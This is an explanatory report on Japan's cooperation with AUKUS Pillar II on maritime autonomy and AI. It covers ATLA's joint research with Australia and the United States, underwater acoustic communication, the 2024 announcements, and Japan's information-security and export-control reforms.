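# Japan's cooperation with AUKUS Pillar II on AI and autonomous systems, and the role of ATLA

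## AUKUS Pillar II, ATLA and Japan's research on autonomous systems before 2024

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I is to provide Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II is joint work on advanced military technology. The Australian Department of Defence lists six areas for it: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and artificial intelligence, and hypersonic weapons together with defences against them. According to the department, Pillar II aims in the near term to get this technology into service quickly and to make the three militaries better able to operate together.

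Japan is not a member of AUKUS. In April 2024, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States said they were considering cooperation with Japan on Pillar II. That September they named maritime autonomous systems as the first area of cooperation, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *ＡＵＫＵＳ「第２の柱」に関する取組の一環として行われる海洋無人機システムに係る実験演習への参加について* (2025). These are uncrewed surface and underwater craft that carry out at least part of a mission without continuous human control.

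Before 2024, Japan's defence technology agency, ATLA, had done years of research with all three AUKUS countries. This research took place outside AUKUS, under separate bilateral agreements. Research with Britain included an air-to-air missile and the certification of jet engines, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Defense Equipment and Technology Cooperation*. Research with Australia and with the United States came to include autonomous systems. The trilateral channel between Australia, Japan and the United States got its own research arrangement only in May 2024.

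### ATLA and its place in the Ministry of Defense

The Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA) dates from 1 October 2015, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *About JMOD*. Before that, several offices shared the work of equipping Japan's forces. Yamaoka (2015), *Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (ATLA)*, a briefing that a division director gave two months after the founding, lists the offices that were merged. ATLA took in the whole of the old Technical Research and Development Institute, parts of the ministry's finance and procurement offices, and parts of the logistics and engineering divisions of the army, navy and air staffs. It had 1,780 people, 407 of them in uniform. Yamaoka's reasons for the merger were a worsening security situation, the need for acquisition reform, the state of Japan's defence industry, and the growing share of defence technology that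 countries develop together.

ATLA lists cooperation with other countries on equipment and technology among its missions, along with research, project management, support for the defence industry and cost control. ATLA says its commissioner oversees a deputy who is also chief defence scientist, a secretariat, five departments, and research and test centres. The Naval Systems Research Center is the most relevant here and, according to ATLA's *R&D*, handles ships, underwater weapons and acoustic equipment. Other centres cover ground systems and air systems, and the Future Capabilities Development Center covers electronics and information technology.

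That layout may not last. On 17 November 2026 the government told the ruling parties that it wanted to regroup the research institutes by function, because the present division by land, sea and air leads to overlapping research. 洪 (2026), in *日本將重組國防裝備研究所 強化自衛隊警戒和指揮等職能部門*, drawing on the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, listed five functions:

- reconnaissance and warning
- command and control, with AI to support decisions
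- tanks, ships and aircraft
- physical attack, as with missiles
- non-physical attack, as with lasers

Undersea drones do not fit neatly under any one of these, because the hull seems to belong with ships and the software with command and control.

The Japan Ministry of Defense (2019) calls ATLA an "external bureau", meaning that it belongs to the ministry but stands outside the internal bureaus, which set basic policy. According to the Japan Cabinet Secretariat's *Ministry of Defense* (2019), the Bureau of Defense Policy is responsible for foreign relations and for basic policy on defence, security and operations. ATLA's Department of Equipment Policy plans international cooperation on equipment, and its Department of Technology Strategy plans research and development. The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, use what ATLA develops and buys. So ministers and the Bureau of Defense Policy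 decide whether Japan should work with AUKUS at all, while ATLA deals with what the engineers on each side would test.

This division may also change. In July 2026 the government was considering a new Defense Ministry bureau for international policy, which would start work in the fiscal year beginning April 2027. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulling Establishing New Bureau at Defense Ministry* (2026), the bureau would take over the International Policy Division from the Bureau of Defense Policy and would probably handle transfers of equipment to friendly countries. ATLA now does much of the work on these transfers.

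Agreements between governments determine what ATLA may sign with a foreign partner. The one with Australia is the 2014 *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of Australia*, published by the Japan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which covers transfers of defence equipment and technology. Under this agreement, the two governments first choose a project and confirm it through diplomatic channels. A joint committee, which includes one representative each from Japan's defence, foreign and economy ministries, then decides which equipment and technology may be transferred. Finally, the "competent authorities", which for Japan are the defence and economy ministries, settle who transfers what to whom and on what terms. Japan's agreement with Britain, also published by the foreign ministry, has the same clause on these detailed arrangements.

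ATLA is not on the list of competent authorities, and it did not yet exist in 2014. It acts as part of the Ministry of Defense. When Japan and Australia signed an undersea research project in January 2024, the ministry's notice listed the two defence ministries as the parties. Naval News' *Australia and Japan to Collaborate on Undersea Warfare Technologies* reported that Matsumoto Kyosuke, ATLA's director general for technology strategy, signed for Japan. ATLA can therefore conclude a project on the ministry's behalf, but it cannot decide alone which technology leaves Japan.

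The 2014 agreement also prohibits Japan and Australia from passing technology received from each other to another government without the other's prior consent. Australia therefore needs Japan's consent to share such technology with its AUKUS partners, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Research with Australia and the United States

The Australian partner in nearly all of this is the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence. Its first project with ATLA, on the flow of water around hulls, began in December 2015. It was the first joint defence research between the two countries, according to Marine Technology News' *Australia, Japan Partner for Hydrodynamics Research* (2015).

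The next round of joint research added autonomy. In August 2021, ATLA and DSTG started two four-year programmes, as Grevatt reported in *Japan, Australia launch defence technology projects*. One continued the marine work with a study of propeller noise. The other, "multivehicle autonomy", was meant to let uncrewed systems operate in difficult terrain and under threat without GPS signals or map information. The Japan Ministry of Defense lists this project as research on "Multi-Unmanned Ground Vehicle Autonomy Technology".

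A vehicle with no GPS and no map has to build a map as it moves and work out its own position on it at the same time. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping. It is difficult because an error in position distorts the map, and a distorted map worsens the next estimate of position. ATLA described its own research programme on the problem in *ＵＧＶ周辺環境認識技術の研究*. Each ground vehicle scanned its surroundings with lidar (ranging by laser) and a pair of infrared cameras, and the researchers then combined the data from several vehicles into one three-dimensional map. It is unclear how much of this work went into the joint project, but both addressed the same task. Submerged craft face a closely similar problem because satellite signals do not reach them.

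The two projects were meant to establish "basic technologies" for later use. An ATLA spokesperson told Grevatt that the agency did not, at that point, expect them to lead to joint development or production of equipment.

Paperwork was part of the obstacle to joint research with the United States, because each new project needed its own memorandum of understanding. In January 2023 the two defence ministers signed a single memorandum on research, development, test and evaluation that covers projects in general. Its purpose is to simplify the procedures for each project, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *日米装備・技術協力の深化* (2023). The US release reprinted by Defence Review Asia (2023) describes the memorandum as legally binding and lists autonomous systems, high-power microwaves and defence against hypersonic weapons among its fields. The memorandum does not start any research itself,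 but it makes new projects easier to start.

In the same January explainer, the Japan Ministry of Defense said that concrete cooperation on autonomous systems would begin within the year. It began on 22 December 2023, when the ministry and the US Department of Defense signed an agreement for a joint project on AI for uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force's *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research* calls the project Overwhelming Response through Collaborative Autonomy. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *防衛省及び米国防省による「無人航空機へ適用するAI技術に係る日米共同研究」に関する事業取決めの署名について* (2023) describes its subject as AI technology for an uncrewed aircraft's decisions about how to act. Both governments expected to use the result in aircraft that fly alongside Japan's next fighter, and both traced the project to a December 2022 joint statement on that fighter. Neither mentioned the January memorandum in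 its announcement.

*戦闘支援無人機へのＡＩ実装に向けての取り組み*, a presentation by 池田, the head of an ATLA aircraft development office, uses the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI that picks a target out of sensor data works in the first half of the loop. "Decisions about how to act" belong to the second half, a newer use of AI in which the software takes the state of the aircraft and its surroundings and chooses, for example, which course to fly next. ATLA planned to build an uncrewed test aircraft, load trial AI into it, and show that it could fly on the AI's commands. This would test whether the link from software to aircraft works, but would fall far short of showing that the software chooses well in combat.

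The first proposal for three-way cooperation also concerned uncrewed aircraft. Air Recognition reported that in October 2023 President Biden and Prime Minister Albanese said they wanted to explore such cooperation with Japan. Although both leaders' countries belong to AUKUS, the proposal was separate from it because Britain was not involved.

Australia and Japan also signed a research, development, test and evaluation arrangement in June 2023. The Japan Ministry of Defense's *Joint Statement on Implementing Our Shared Ambition* (2023) welcomed it as "an enduring framework to streamline and elevate cooperation". Like the US memorandum, it lets the two countries add individual projects under existing terms. The first project, on underwater research, followed on 23 January 2024.

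### Why underwater craft need autonomy

Radio waves travel only a short way in seawater, so a submerged craft and its operators exchange data as sound. ATLA's *タリスマン・セイバー２５での水中音響通信の実験演習* describes this underwater acoustic communication as a technology for giving instructions to underwater drones.

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. If an uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is 15 km from its control ship, an order sent by sound takes 15,000 ÷ 1,500 = 10 seconds to arrive and the reply takes another 10, so the operator waits 20 seconds to learn that the vehicle has received the order. A radio signal through air would make the same round trip in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

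Suppose the UUV is moving at 2 metres a second, roughly four knots, and its sonar picks up a rock 30 metres ahead. It will reach the rock in 15 seconds. If it reports the rock and waits for advice, the advice will arrive five seconds after the collision, so the craft has to steer around the rock by itself. Japan and the United States later took up this problem. In June 2025 they signed an arrangement for joint research on UUVs that detect and avoid hazards during long missions, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *防衛省及び米国防省による「無人水中航走体の水中障害物回避に係る日米共同研究」に関する事業取決めの署名について* (2025).

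Moving the ship to within 1.5 km would cut the round trip to two seconds, which is tolerable for many uses, but it would defeat much of the purpose of sending an uncrewed craft. Range also limits how much data the link can carry, because seawater absorbs high-frequency sound sooner than low-frequency sound, and the high frequencies can carry more data. A 15 km link therefore cannot carry live video. An adversary can also listen to the signals.

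Echoes also interfere with the signal. If a transmitter and a receiver are 1,000 metres apart and both 50 metres down, sound that bounces off the surface travels about 1,005 metres and arrives some 3.3 milliseconds after sound that goes straight across. At 1,000 symbols a second, each symbol lasts one millisecond, so its echo overlaps the third and fourth symbols after it, and the receiver has to separate them. In a real sea, sound reaches the receiver by many such paths at once, and they shift with the waves. Temperature, salt and depth also change the speed of sound and bend its path, so equipment that works well in one sea can work badly in another.

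People can still choose the mission's area, task and limits beforehand, and make less urgent decisions while the communications link is working. The craft needs to be able to make urgent decisions itself, and to operate without human input during the hours when the link is down.

### The undersea project of January 2024

ATLA published a research plan for underwater defence in *水中防衛の取組* (2020), and in 2023 it showed work on a long-endurance UUV and on an underwater wireless link that combines light with sound. *Japan's National Defense Technology Strategy* (Mishima, 2023), a talk by ATLA's chief technology officer, put defence research and development at about 3.5 trillion yen for fiscal 2023 to 2027, up from 0.8 trillion in the previous five-year programme, and listed UUV control among the major projects.

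The Australian Department of Defence (2024) announced the project with Japan as one on "robotic and autonomous systems for undersea warfare". The work is narrower, as described in the Japan Ministry of Defense's *防衛省及び豪州国防省による「水中自律型無人機に関する日豪共同研究」に関する事業取決めの署名について* (2024). An ATLA spokesperson gave Majumdar much the same account in English in *Japan, Australia to develop communication technologies for undersea RAS*.

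ATLA and DSTG connect the simulators that each country already owns for testing underwater acoustic communication. Each side contributes its data on the marine environment and its acoustic models, which predict how a signal will travel. They run simulations under a range of scenarios and use the results to derive what the spokesperson called "evaluation indices", which are agreed measures of how well a link performs. The ministry did not specify these measures in its notice. Engineers commonly look at the share of messages that arrive intact, the data rate, and the range at which the link fails.

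Before developing a shared modem or vehicle, two navies whose UUVs are to exchange messages must agree on what counts as a message getting through, and under what conditions. If each side tests only in its own waters and by its own measures, its results are of little use to the other. Connected simulators also let them try many combinations of sea conditions and equipment without paying for ships. However, a simulation's accuracy depends on its models, which are least certain in the cluttered, shifting water where a link is most likely to fail, so the equipment must eventually be tested at sea.

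The project deals with the channel through which autonomous craft would coordinate and leaves their decision-making for later work, so it contains little AI, at least as the two governments describe it. Tanya Monro, then Australia's chief defence scientist, told the Australian Department of Defence that it would "build a foundation for future joint research on robotic and collaborative autonomy". The Royal Australian Air Force gives its completion date as 2027, and the two defence ministers still listed it as ongoing in September 2025, according to the Japan Ministry of Defense's *Japan-Australia Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (2025).

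## The 2024 announcement and the choice of maritime autonomy

By early 2024 some Japanese politicians wanted more than bilateral research. In November 2023 Taro Aso, a former prime minister and vice-president of the ruling party, said in a speech in Canberra that Japan should join AUKUS and turn it into "JAUKUS". According to George Mulgan's *Can Japan contribute to AUKUS?* (2024), he did not explain what Japan would do in it. *Japan signals interest in AUKUS defence tech partnership* (Arab News, 2024) reported that in March 2024 a Japanese official expressed interest in discussing cooperation on advanced military technology with the three members. The three governments announced their own position on 8 April 2024.

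### The statement of 8 April 2024

Most of the AUKUS defence ministers' joint statement concerns submarines, trade rules and industry. Richard Marles of Australia, Grant Shapps of the United Kingdom and Lloyd Austin of the United States mentioned Japan in one sentence near the end: "we are considering cooperation with Japan on AUKUS Pillar II advanced capability projects".

This committed them to very little. They did not invite Japan to anything, and they spoke of projects, so Japan might take part in one piece of work and have no role in the rest. They promised consultations during 2024 with "prospective partners" about what each could contribute and gain. Japan was the only prospective partner they named. They also said they had developed "principles and models" for bringing other countries into individual projects. The statement does not set these out, apart from a list of factors the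 three would take into account:

- technological innovation
- financing
- industrial strengths
- the ability to protect sensitive data and information adequately
- the effect on peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific

The list is open-ended ("factors such as") and has no weights or minimum standards, so a government could not tell from it how much money, or how strict a secrecy law, would be enough. Doubts about Japan centred on the protection of information. The ministers cited Japan's unspecified "strengths" and its close defence partnerships with all three countries in its favour.

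On 9 April Justin McFarlin, a US defence official, said that he and his colleagues looked for the "AUKUS difference" in Pillar II projects, meaning whatever would make a project better with three countries than with one or two (Clark, 2024, *AUKUS Partners Focus on Indo-Pacific Security in Shaping Joint Capabilities*). This criterion is awkward for Japan, because ATLA could already do research with Australia or the United States under bilateral arrangements. A Pillar II project with Japan would presumably have to offer something those arrangements could not, such as equipment that works with the forces of all four countries.

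None of this made Japan a member of AUKUS. The British government wrote in *AUKUS partnership to consult with other nations including Japan on military capability* that the AUKUS partners were considering Japan for "some elements" of Pillar II, and that the submarine work, Pillar I, would "always remain a trilateral endeavour". A US military official later told DefenseScoop that opening Pillar I to more countries could be "decades from now". DefenseScoop's *AUKUS eyes opportunities for expansion* (2024) attributed this largely to the sensitivity of American submarine technology.

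Japan was not asking for nuclear-powered submarines. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had questioned the idea in 2022, citing Japan's atomic energy law and the running costs. George Mulgan also doubts that such submarines would add much militarily. Japan has 22 diesel-electric submarines, the newest of which are almost silent on battery power. Its basic strategy is to wait in the straits for an enemy to pass, which makes little use of a nuclear submarine's speed and endurance.

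### Reactions in the four capitals and in Beijing

The week before the announcement, Rahm Emanuel, the US ambassador in Tokyo, had written in the Wall Street Journal that Japan was "about to become the first additional Pillar II partner", InnovationAus reported. The ministers did not go nearly that far. Shapps sounded keener on social media, where he wrote that the three were "scoping like-minded nations, including Japan, to join" some Pillar II work, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

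Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, was more careful. When a journalist asked him on 9 April how he could rebuild ties with China while expanding AUKUS, he replied, "What is not proposed is to expand the membership of AUKUS" (PM Transcripts, *Press Conference*, 2024). He said the partners would look at Pillar II "project by project" and called Japan "a natural candidate". Marles added that AUKUS was a technology-sharing agreement and not a security alliance.

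Jackson and Murakami (2024), in *Australia PM says there are no plans to expand AUKUS core members*, took this as a sign that the three countries differed over new members. They probably did, but Emanuel and Albanese did not flatly contradict each other, because Emanuel had predicted a partner in Pillar II while Albanese ruled out a fourth member of AUKUS. Emanuel correctly predicted that Japan would be the first such partner, but he was wrong about how soon.

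The Japanese government was also cautious. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the chief cabinet secretary, said that nothing had been decided, according to Reuters' *Japan could join part of Aukus security pact* (2024). Minoru Kihara, the defence minister, said Japan would "steadfastly support" closer defence ties among the three AUKUS members. On 10 April Kishida met President Joe Biden in Washington. Biden said the partners were exploring how Japan could join work on advanced capabilities "including AI, autonomous systems". Kishida said only that specific areas would follow after further consideration. George Mulgan, who collected these remarks, concluded that Japan would very probably take part in Pillar II. Two weeks after the meeting, Bonnie Jenkins of the US State Department said, "We do not have a timeline for Japan or other countries", according to Kompas' *There is no certainty for Japan in AUKUS*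 (2024).

China objected on 8 April, before the ministers had published anything. Asked about reports of talks with Japan, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China was "gravely concerned" and accused the three AUKUS countries of building exclusive groupings, feeding an arms race and ignoring the risk of nuclear proliferation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on April 8, 2024*, 2024). Responding to the announcement the next day, she cited Japan's "not-too-distant history of militarist aggression" and called on Japan to stay out of small military groupings (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on April 9, 2024*, 2024).

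The proliferation complaint has little bearing on Japan's case, since it concerns the reactors in Pillar I and the ministers had raised only Pillar II. The complaint about blocs and an arms race applies because the partners want Pillar II technology for their armed forces and say they want to deter aggression in the region.

### The case for including Japan

Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state and a leading advocate of wider participation, thought Japan could contribute in "advanced robotics, cyber initiatives and some work in anti-submarine warfare", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan to discuss AUKUS defense tech partnership*. Tom Corben of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney thought Japan had "niche technological advantages" in quantum technology, uncrewed systems, cyber security and AI.

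George Mulgan, who gives the most detail, reports that in 2022 Japan announced plans for underwater drones to lay and remove sea mines, adding to those it already had for finding them. Japan followed in 2023 with a roadmap for building autonomous underwater vehicles domestically by 2030, and a plan for a consortium of some 40 agencies, companies and research institutions to make them. Another project, due to start in 2025, was to produce a drone able to dive to 7,000 metres. She also mentions joint work with the United States on intercepting hypersonic weapons, and the bilateral research on AI for uncrewed aircraft.

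Most of these are plans, so they are better evidence of funding and intent than of finished technology. One purpose of the consortium was to catch up with American, British and Chinese work in the field, which suggests that Japan could learn as much from Pillar II as it could contribute. The undersea research that ATLA and DSTG began in January 2024 overlaps with Pillar II in subject, but only Japan and Australia are parties to it. George Mulgan therefore goes too far in also counting it as a sign that Japan was already in a "JAUKUS-type arrangement".

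Others were more interested in manufacturing than research. Ryosuke Hanada, a researcher in Sydney, argued that Japan could supply workers and resources for making intermediate materials for military equipment. He called it a potential "force multiplier", according to Macquarie University's *U.S., U.K. and Australia consider working with Japan on AUKUS security pact* (2024). Radio Free Asia's *Japan can aid lagging US defense industrial base* reported that Emanuel made a similar argument about American production backlogs. The Japan Times noted that taking part could open new opportunities for Japan's defence industry, which the government was trying to build up. These benefits depend on the partners eventually manufacturing together, a much bigger step than joint research or trials.

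Japan's existing ties with all three members made it easier to win support for the idea. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who commanded the US Navy's submarine forces, said at the conference covered by Breaking Defense that the United States already shared "a ton of technology" with Japan. The Australian public was also fairly receptive. In a 2023 United States Studies Centre poll, 54 per cent of Australians favoured expanding AUKUS to include Japan, down from 62 per cent the year before, and only 10 per cent were against.

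### The case for waiting

Andrew Hastie, the Australian opposition's defence spokesman, told Breaking Defense that the focus of AUKUS "should remain with the three countries already involved". A diplomatic source told Jackson and Murakami that the Australian government worried a fourth country would complicate the submarine project and draw attention away from it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Let AUKUS be AUKUS* cites accounts that both Australia and Britain wanted to resolve "existing complications" among the three members before inviting Japan.

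One of the bluntest arguments for waiting came from an unnamed Japanese official, who told Jackson and Murakami that talk of more members "when nothing's been achieved with AUKUS yet" would only disrupt the cooperation that expansion was supposed to rest on.

In April 2024 the public record partly supported this official. Under Pillar II the ministers could cite a first meeting of defence investors in February, an innovation contest that had opened in March, and an industry forum due to meet for the first time the day after their statement. They said much of the other work was classified. But Vice Admiral Martin Connell, Britain's Second Sea Lord, said the three countries had taken seabed technology from concept to a trial on Australian and British ships within six months. So "nothing" was an exaggeration, though the partners had little in regular service.

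Connell and Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, both rejected the idea that new partners would slow the submarines down. Any delay would depend largely on how the partners took part. The diplomatic source and the Japanese official were both talking about a fourth member, which might expect a say in everything, including the joint council where the three countries agree on what their forces need. A country that joins one experiment mostly takes up the time of the people running it. The project-by-project approach therefore answers much of the objection, though someone still has to negotiate access and security terms for each project.

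Japan's participation was also uncertain for domestic reasons. *AUKUS Pillar 2*, Broinowski's briefing for the Australian parliament, cited the low approval rating of Kishida's cabinet and constitutional and budgetary limits. Kishida left office that October, but the consultations continued.

### Maritime autonomy as the first area

On 17 September 2024, Albanese, Biden and the new British prime minister, Keir Starmer, named maritime autonomy as an "initial area of cooperation" with Japan. In PM Transcripts' *Joint Leaders Statement to Mark the Third Anniversary of AUKUS* (2024), they wrote that after a first round of consultations that year, the partners and Japan were looking for ways "to improve interoperability of their maritime autonomous systems".

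Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and machines to exchange data and commands and act together. Suppose a Japanese UUV finds a mine and an Australian surface craft has to pass the report to an American ship. The three navies must first agree on how to encode and encrypt the message, how to express the position and time, and whose operators may send orders in return. They don't have to give up their own vehicles or build a new one together. Jiji Press' *Japan, AUKUS to Cooperate on Maritime Autonomous Systems* described the plan as cooperation in "developing" such systems, which is more than the leaders had said.

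A common standard becomes more valuable as the number of systems grows. The three partners planned to bring together about 30 systems later in 2024 in Maritime Big Play, their series of experiments with autonomous systems at sea. If engineers had to link every pair of 30 systems separately, they would need to build 435 links (30 × 29 ÷ 2). With a shared standard, they would need only 30 adaptations, one for each system. Separate two-country projects could easily miss this gain, so it is a fair answer to McFarlin's question about the "AUKUS difference".

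The only reason the leaders gave for choosing this field was Japan's "deep technical expertise". Gaucher had offered a more practical reason in April, when he cited uncrewed systems as an example of easy cooperation: "There's tens of countries that operate unmanned, so why wouldn't we want to partner?" The field also suited work already under way, including Maritime Big Play and ATLA and DSTG's joint study of underwater communication. Connecting vehicles probably also requires less disclosure than designing them together, because each country can keep its sonar and navigation software to itself. However, Connell had warned that seabed technology "rapidly gets into classified" areas.

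Talks with Canada, New Zealand and South Korea were at an earlier stage. The leaders were consulting those countries "to identify possibilities for collaboration", so they had not yet chosen a field for cooperation. The Japan Times inferred that the plans with Japan might be moving faster than those with the others.

### What the partners had not agreed

The April and September statements contain no budget for work with Japan, no treaty, and no formal status such as associate member. They also name no AI project for Japan, although Biden had mentioned AI in April. The three partners did have AI projects among themselves. Their defence ministers reported in the *AUKUS statement* (2024) of 26 September that they had put shared algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. Maritime autonomous systems may well contain AI,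 but the partners had offered to work with Japan on connecting the craft and had not mentioned sharing the software that makes the craft's decisions.

Officials and ministers also differed on how far Japan's involvement had progressed. Before the September meeting, a senior US defence official told DefenseScoop, "We have a project that Japan is joining." According to an account published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command the same week, Japan was working on "the maritime autonomy aspect" of Pillar II. The ministers welcomed only "progress on consultations with Japan". On 17 November, the defence ministers of Australia, Japan and the United States met without Britain. The *Australia-Japan-United States Trilateral Defence Ministers’ Meeting November 2024 Joint Statement* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, used almost the same words, welcoming "progress on Japan's consultation with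 AUKUS partners".

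## Information security and export rules: the obstacles and the reforms

The AUKUS ministers' criteria for partners included the ability to protect sensitive information, and in 2024 this was where Japan looked weakest. That April, Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, said Japan had taken some but not all of the steps Washington wanted. Export rules were a separate problem. However well a country protects secrets, it can still need a licence to receive American military technology, and Japan also restricts what its own companies may send abroad.

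Japan has since passed two security laws and opened up most of its arms exports. The United States has loosened its export rules too, but mainly for Australia and Britain.

### Japan's secrecy laws and cyber defences

In August 2023 the Washington Post reported that hackers from China's military had penetrated deep into Japan's classified defence networks. American intelligence had discovered the intrusion in 2020, and senior US officials flew to Tokyo to warn the government. According to the newspaper, they were still dissatisfied with Japan's repairs a year later. The Japanese government replied that it had not confirmed any leak. Even without a confirmed leak, the report gave the AUKUS countries a reason to hesitate before putting their secrets on Japanese networks.

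Critics also pointed to gaps in Japanese law. The main secrecy law, which parliament passed in 2013, covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. Someone who leaks a "specially designated secret" in these fields can go to prison for up to ten years. The law left out most economic and technological information, such as weaknesses in a power grid or in the supply of computer chips.

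Few people in industry held a security clearance, an official finding that someone is fit to handle secrets. Defence contractors' staff could get one under the 2013 law if their work required it, but about 97 per cent of the roughly 130,000 people with clearances were public servants. Companies do much of the research that interests the AUKUS partners, so the shortage of cleared staff limited who could join classified discussions.

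In May 2024 the Diet passed a law on critical economic security information, which took effect in May 2025. It lets the government classify information about vital infrastructure and supply chains, and share it with companies whose staff have passed a background check. The check requires the person's consent and covers matters such as criminal record, finances and foreign ties. The maximum penalty for a leak is five years in prison.

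This law is of limited help to Pillar II because military secrets still come under the 2013 law. An engineer working on a classified sonar, for example, would need a clearance under the older law. The new law probably helps more in peripheral areas, such as the protection of seabed cables, and by getting more companies used to clearances.

Compliance has also been a problem. In July 2024 the Defense Ministry disciplined more than 200 people over several scandals, and the head of the navy stepped down. In one of the scandals, uncleared sailors had access to designated secrets aboard ships, even though the law restricting that access was already ten years old.

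The active cyber defence law, which the Diet passed in May 2025, deals with attacks from outside. It lets the government collect technical data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, such as addresses and times, but not the content of messages. It requires operators of vital infrastructure to report intrusions. The police and the Self-Defense Forces may break into an attacker's server to disable it, normally with prior approval from an independent commission. The law takes effect in stages, and the government planned to have the whole system running in 2027.

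These powers should help Japan notice an attack sooner and stop it at the source. They do not by themselves solve the problem the Washington Post reported, that intruders were already inside military networks. Solving it requires Japan to monitor and maintain those networks better, and outsiders can hardly judge whether it is doing so.

Japan also has a bilateral agreement on protecting classified information with each of the three AUKUS countries. If Britain shares classified information with Japan, Japan cannot automatically discuss it with Australia, so a four-country project needs extra arrangements even if all participants have security clearances.

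### US export rules and the AUKUS exemption

The United States controls military exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These include the US Munitions List, which lists controlled technical data as well as hardware. A company needs permission from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) to export a listed item. Sales by the US government follow a different process, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) explains.

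The list covers only some UUVs. Since September 2025 it has included certain untethered uncrewed vessels heavier than 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kg), according to DDTC (2025), which introduced a licence exemption for UUVs at the same time.

American controls still apply after an item leaves the country. The foreign buyer generally has to ask DDTC for approval again before passing the item to a new user or using it for a new purpose, even after building it into something else. A small American part can therefore make a whole foreign product subject to US control.

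In September 2024 the United States lifted the licence requirement for much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain. A law passed in December 2023 required both countries to have export controls comparable to America's first, and the State Department told Congress in August 2024 that they did. Britain and Australia made matching changes, and AUKUS ministers call the combined exemptions the licence-free environment.

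The text in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* (2026), the US government's online edition of its regulations, sets several conditions:

- The transfer has to take place to or within Australia, Britain or the United States.
- Each party must be an eligible US person registered with DDTC, a government department of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User", meaning an Australian or British organisation that has enrolled and passed its government's review.
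- The item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.
- The transfer must stay below certain values and must not involve making "significant military equipment" abroad.

More than 700 Australian and British organisations had become Authorized Users by the end of 2025, when the State Department issued its final rule in the Federal Register (2025). Over three months, the department compared licence requests for the two countries with the excluded list and found that the list made about 18 per cent of them ineligible for the exemption. It handled these requests, which still need licences, fairly quickly, in an average of 16.6 days.

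As of June 2026 the exemption covered only the three AUKUS countries, and Japan had nothing comparable. A commenter on the draft rule had suggested a general licence for passing unclassified items from the AUKUS countries to other allies in support of AUKUS, or at least faster processing of such requests, which might have helped Japan. The State Department rejected the idea, saying that Congress had wanted to ease trade among the three, "not reexports from those countries to additional countries".

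The Congressional Research Service mentions two lesser routes: broad authorisations that can cover an entire commercial project with Japan, and an exemption for transfers under cooperative research agreements between the US Department of Defense and any foreign government. The exemption could matter a good deal for ATLA, because ATLA's projects with the United States are based on such agreements. But it covers only what the governments have written into the agreement.

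American law would also let the president exempt Japan more generally. This would require a binding bilateral agreement, Japanese export controls at least comparable to America's, and notice to Congress. Canada's experience suggests that Washington takes the requirement for comparable controls seriously. In 1999 the State Department cut back Canada's long-standing exemption after what it described as unauthorised exports and re-exports. It widened the exemption again in 2001, once Canada had tightened its controls.

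The three AUKUS members are meanwhile trying to broaden their own arrangement. On 30 May 2026 their defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps to narrow the list of excluded technologies", in a statement printed in Naval News' *AUKUS Partners Announce Changes To Submarine Agreement* (2026). The list is a particular obstacle to undersea work. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2025), exclude design and manufacturing know-how for certain parts used only in classified payloads or in classified methods of making a UUV harder to detect.

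That could cover the technology in the partners' first signature project, on UUV payloads, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out in *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026). The firm called the ministers' promise a political undertaking, and no government had published a change to the list when it wrote. In its 2025 rule, the State Department had refused to relax this entry, saying it still needed to review such transfers case by case. If the ministers do shorten the list, Australian and British companies will benefit but Japanese ones will not, which will widen the gap between them.

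### Japan's arms export rules

Japan's own rules have changed much more. For decades after 1967 its governments avoided arms exports to almost everyone and made exceptions one at a time. In 2014 the Cabinet replaced that policy with the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology. Under the current text, in Japan's National Security Council's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026), Japan:

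- refuses transfers that would break treaties or UN Security Council resolutions, or that would go to a country against which the Council is acting over an armed attack
- limits other transfers to cases such as those that serve peace or Japan's own security, and examines each one strictly
- in principle makes the receiving government ask for consent before it passes the equipment on or uses it for another purpose

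Until this year, the detailed guidelines limited exports of most finished products to five purposes (rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping), with a major exception for joint development. Rintaro Inoue of the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, writing for the United States Studies Centre, called this exception a "significant loophole". He cites the frigate that Australia chose in 2025, a sale that Japan treats as joint development. Australia's defence minister had said the changes to the ship would amount to translating the combat system and meeting Australian legal requirements, and Inoue thinks "customisation" would be a better word.

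The government relaxed the limits in stages. In December 2023 it allowed Japanese companies to export finished weapons made under a foreign licence to the country that granted the licence. In March 2024 it agreed to let third countries buy the fighter that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). On 21 April 2026 it abolished the five categories, so Japan may now in principle export any finished product (Government of Japan, *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology*, 2026).

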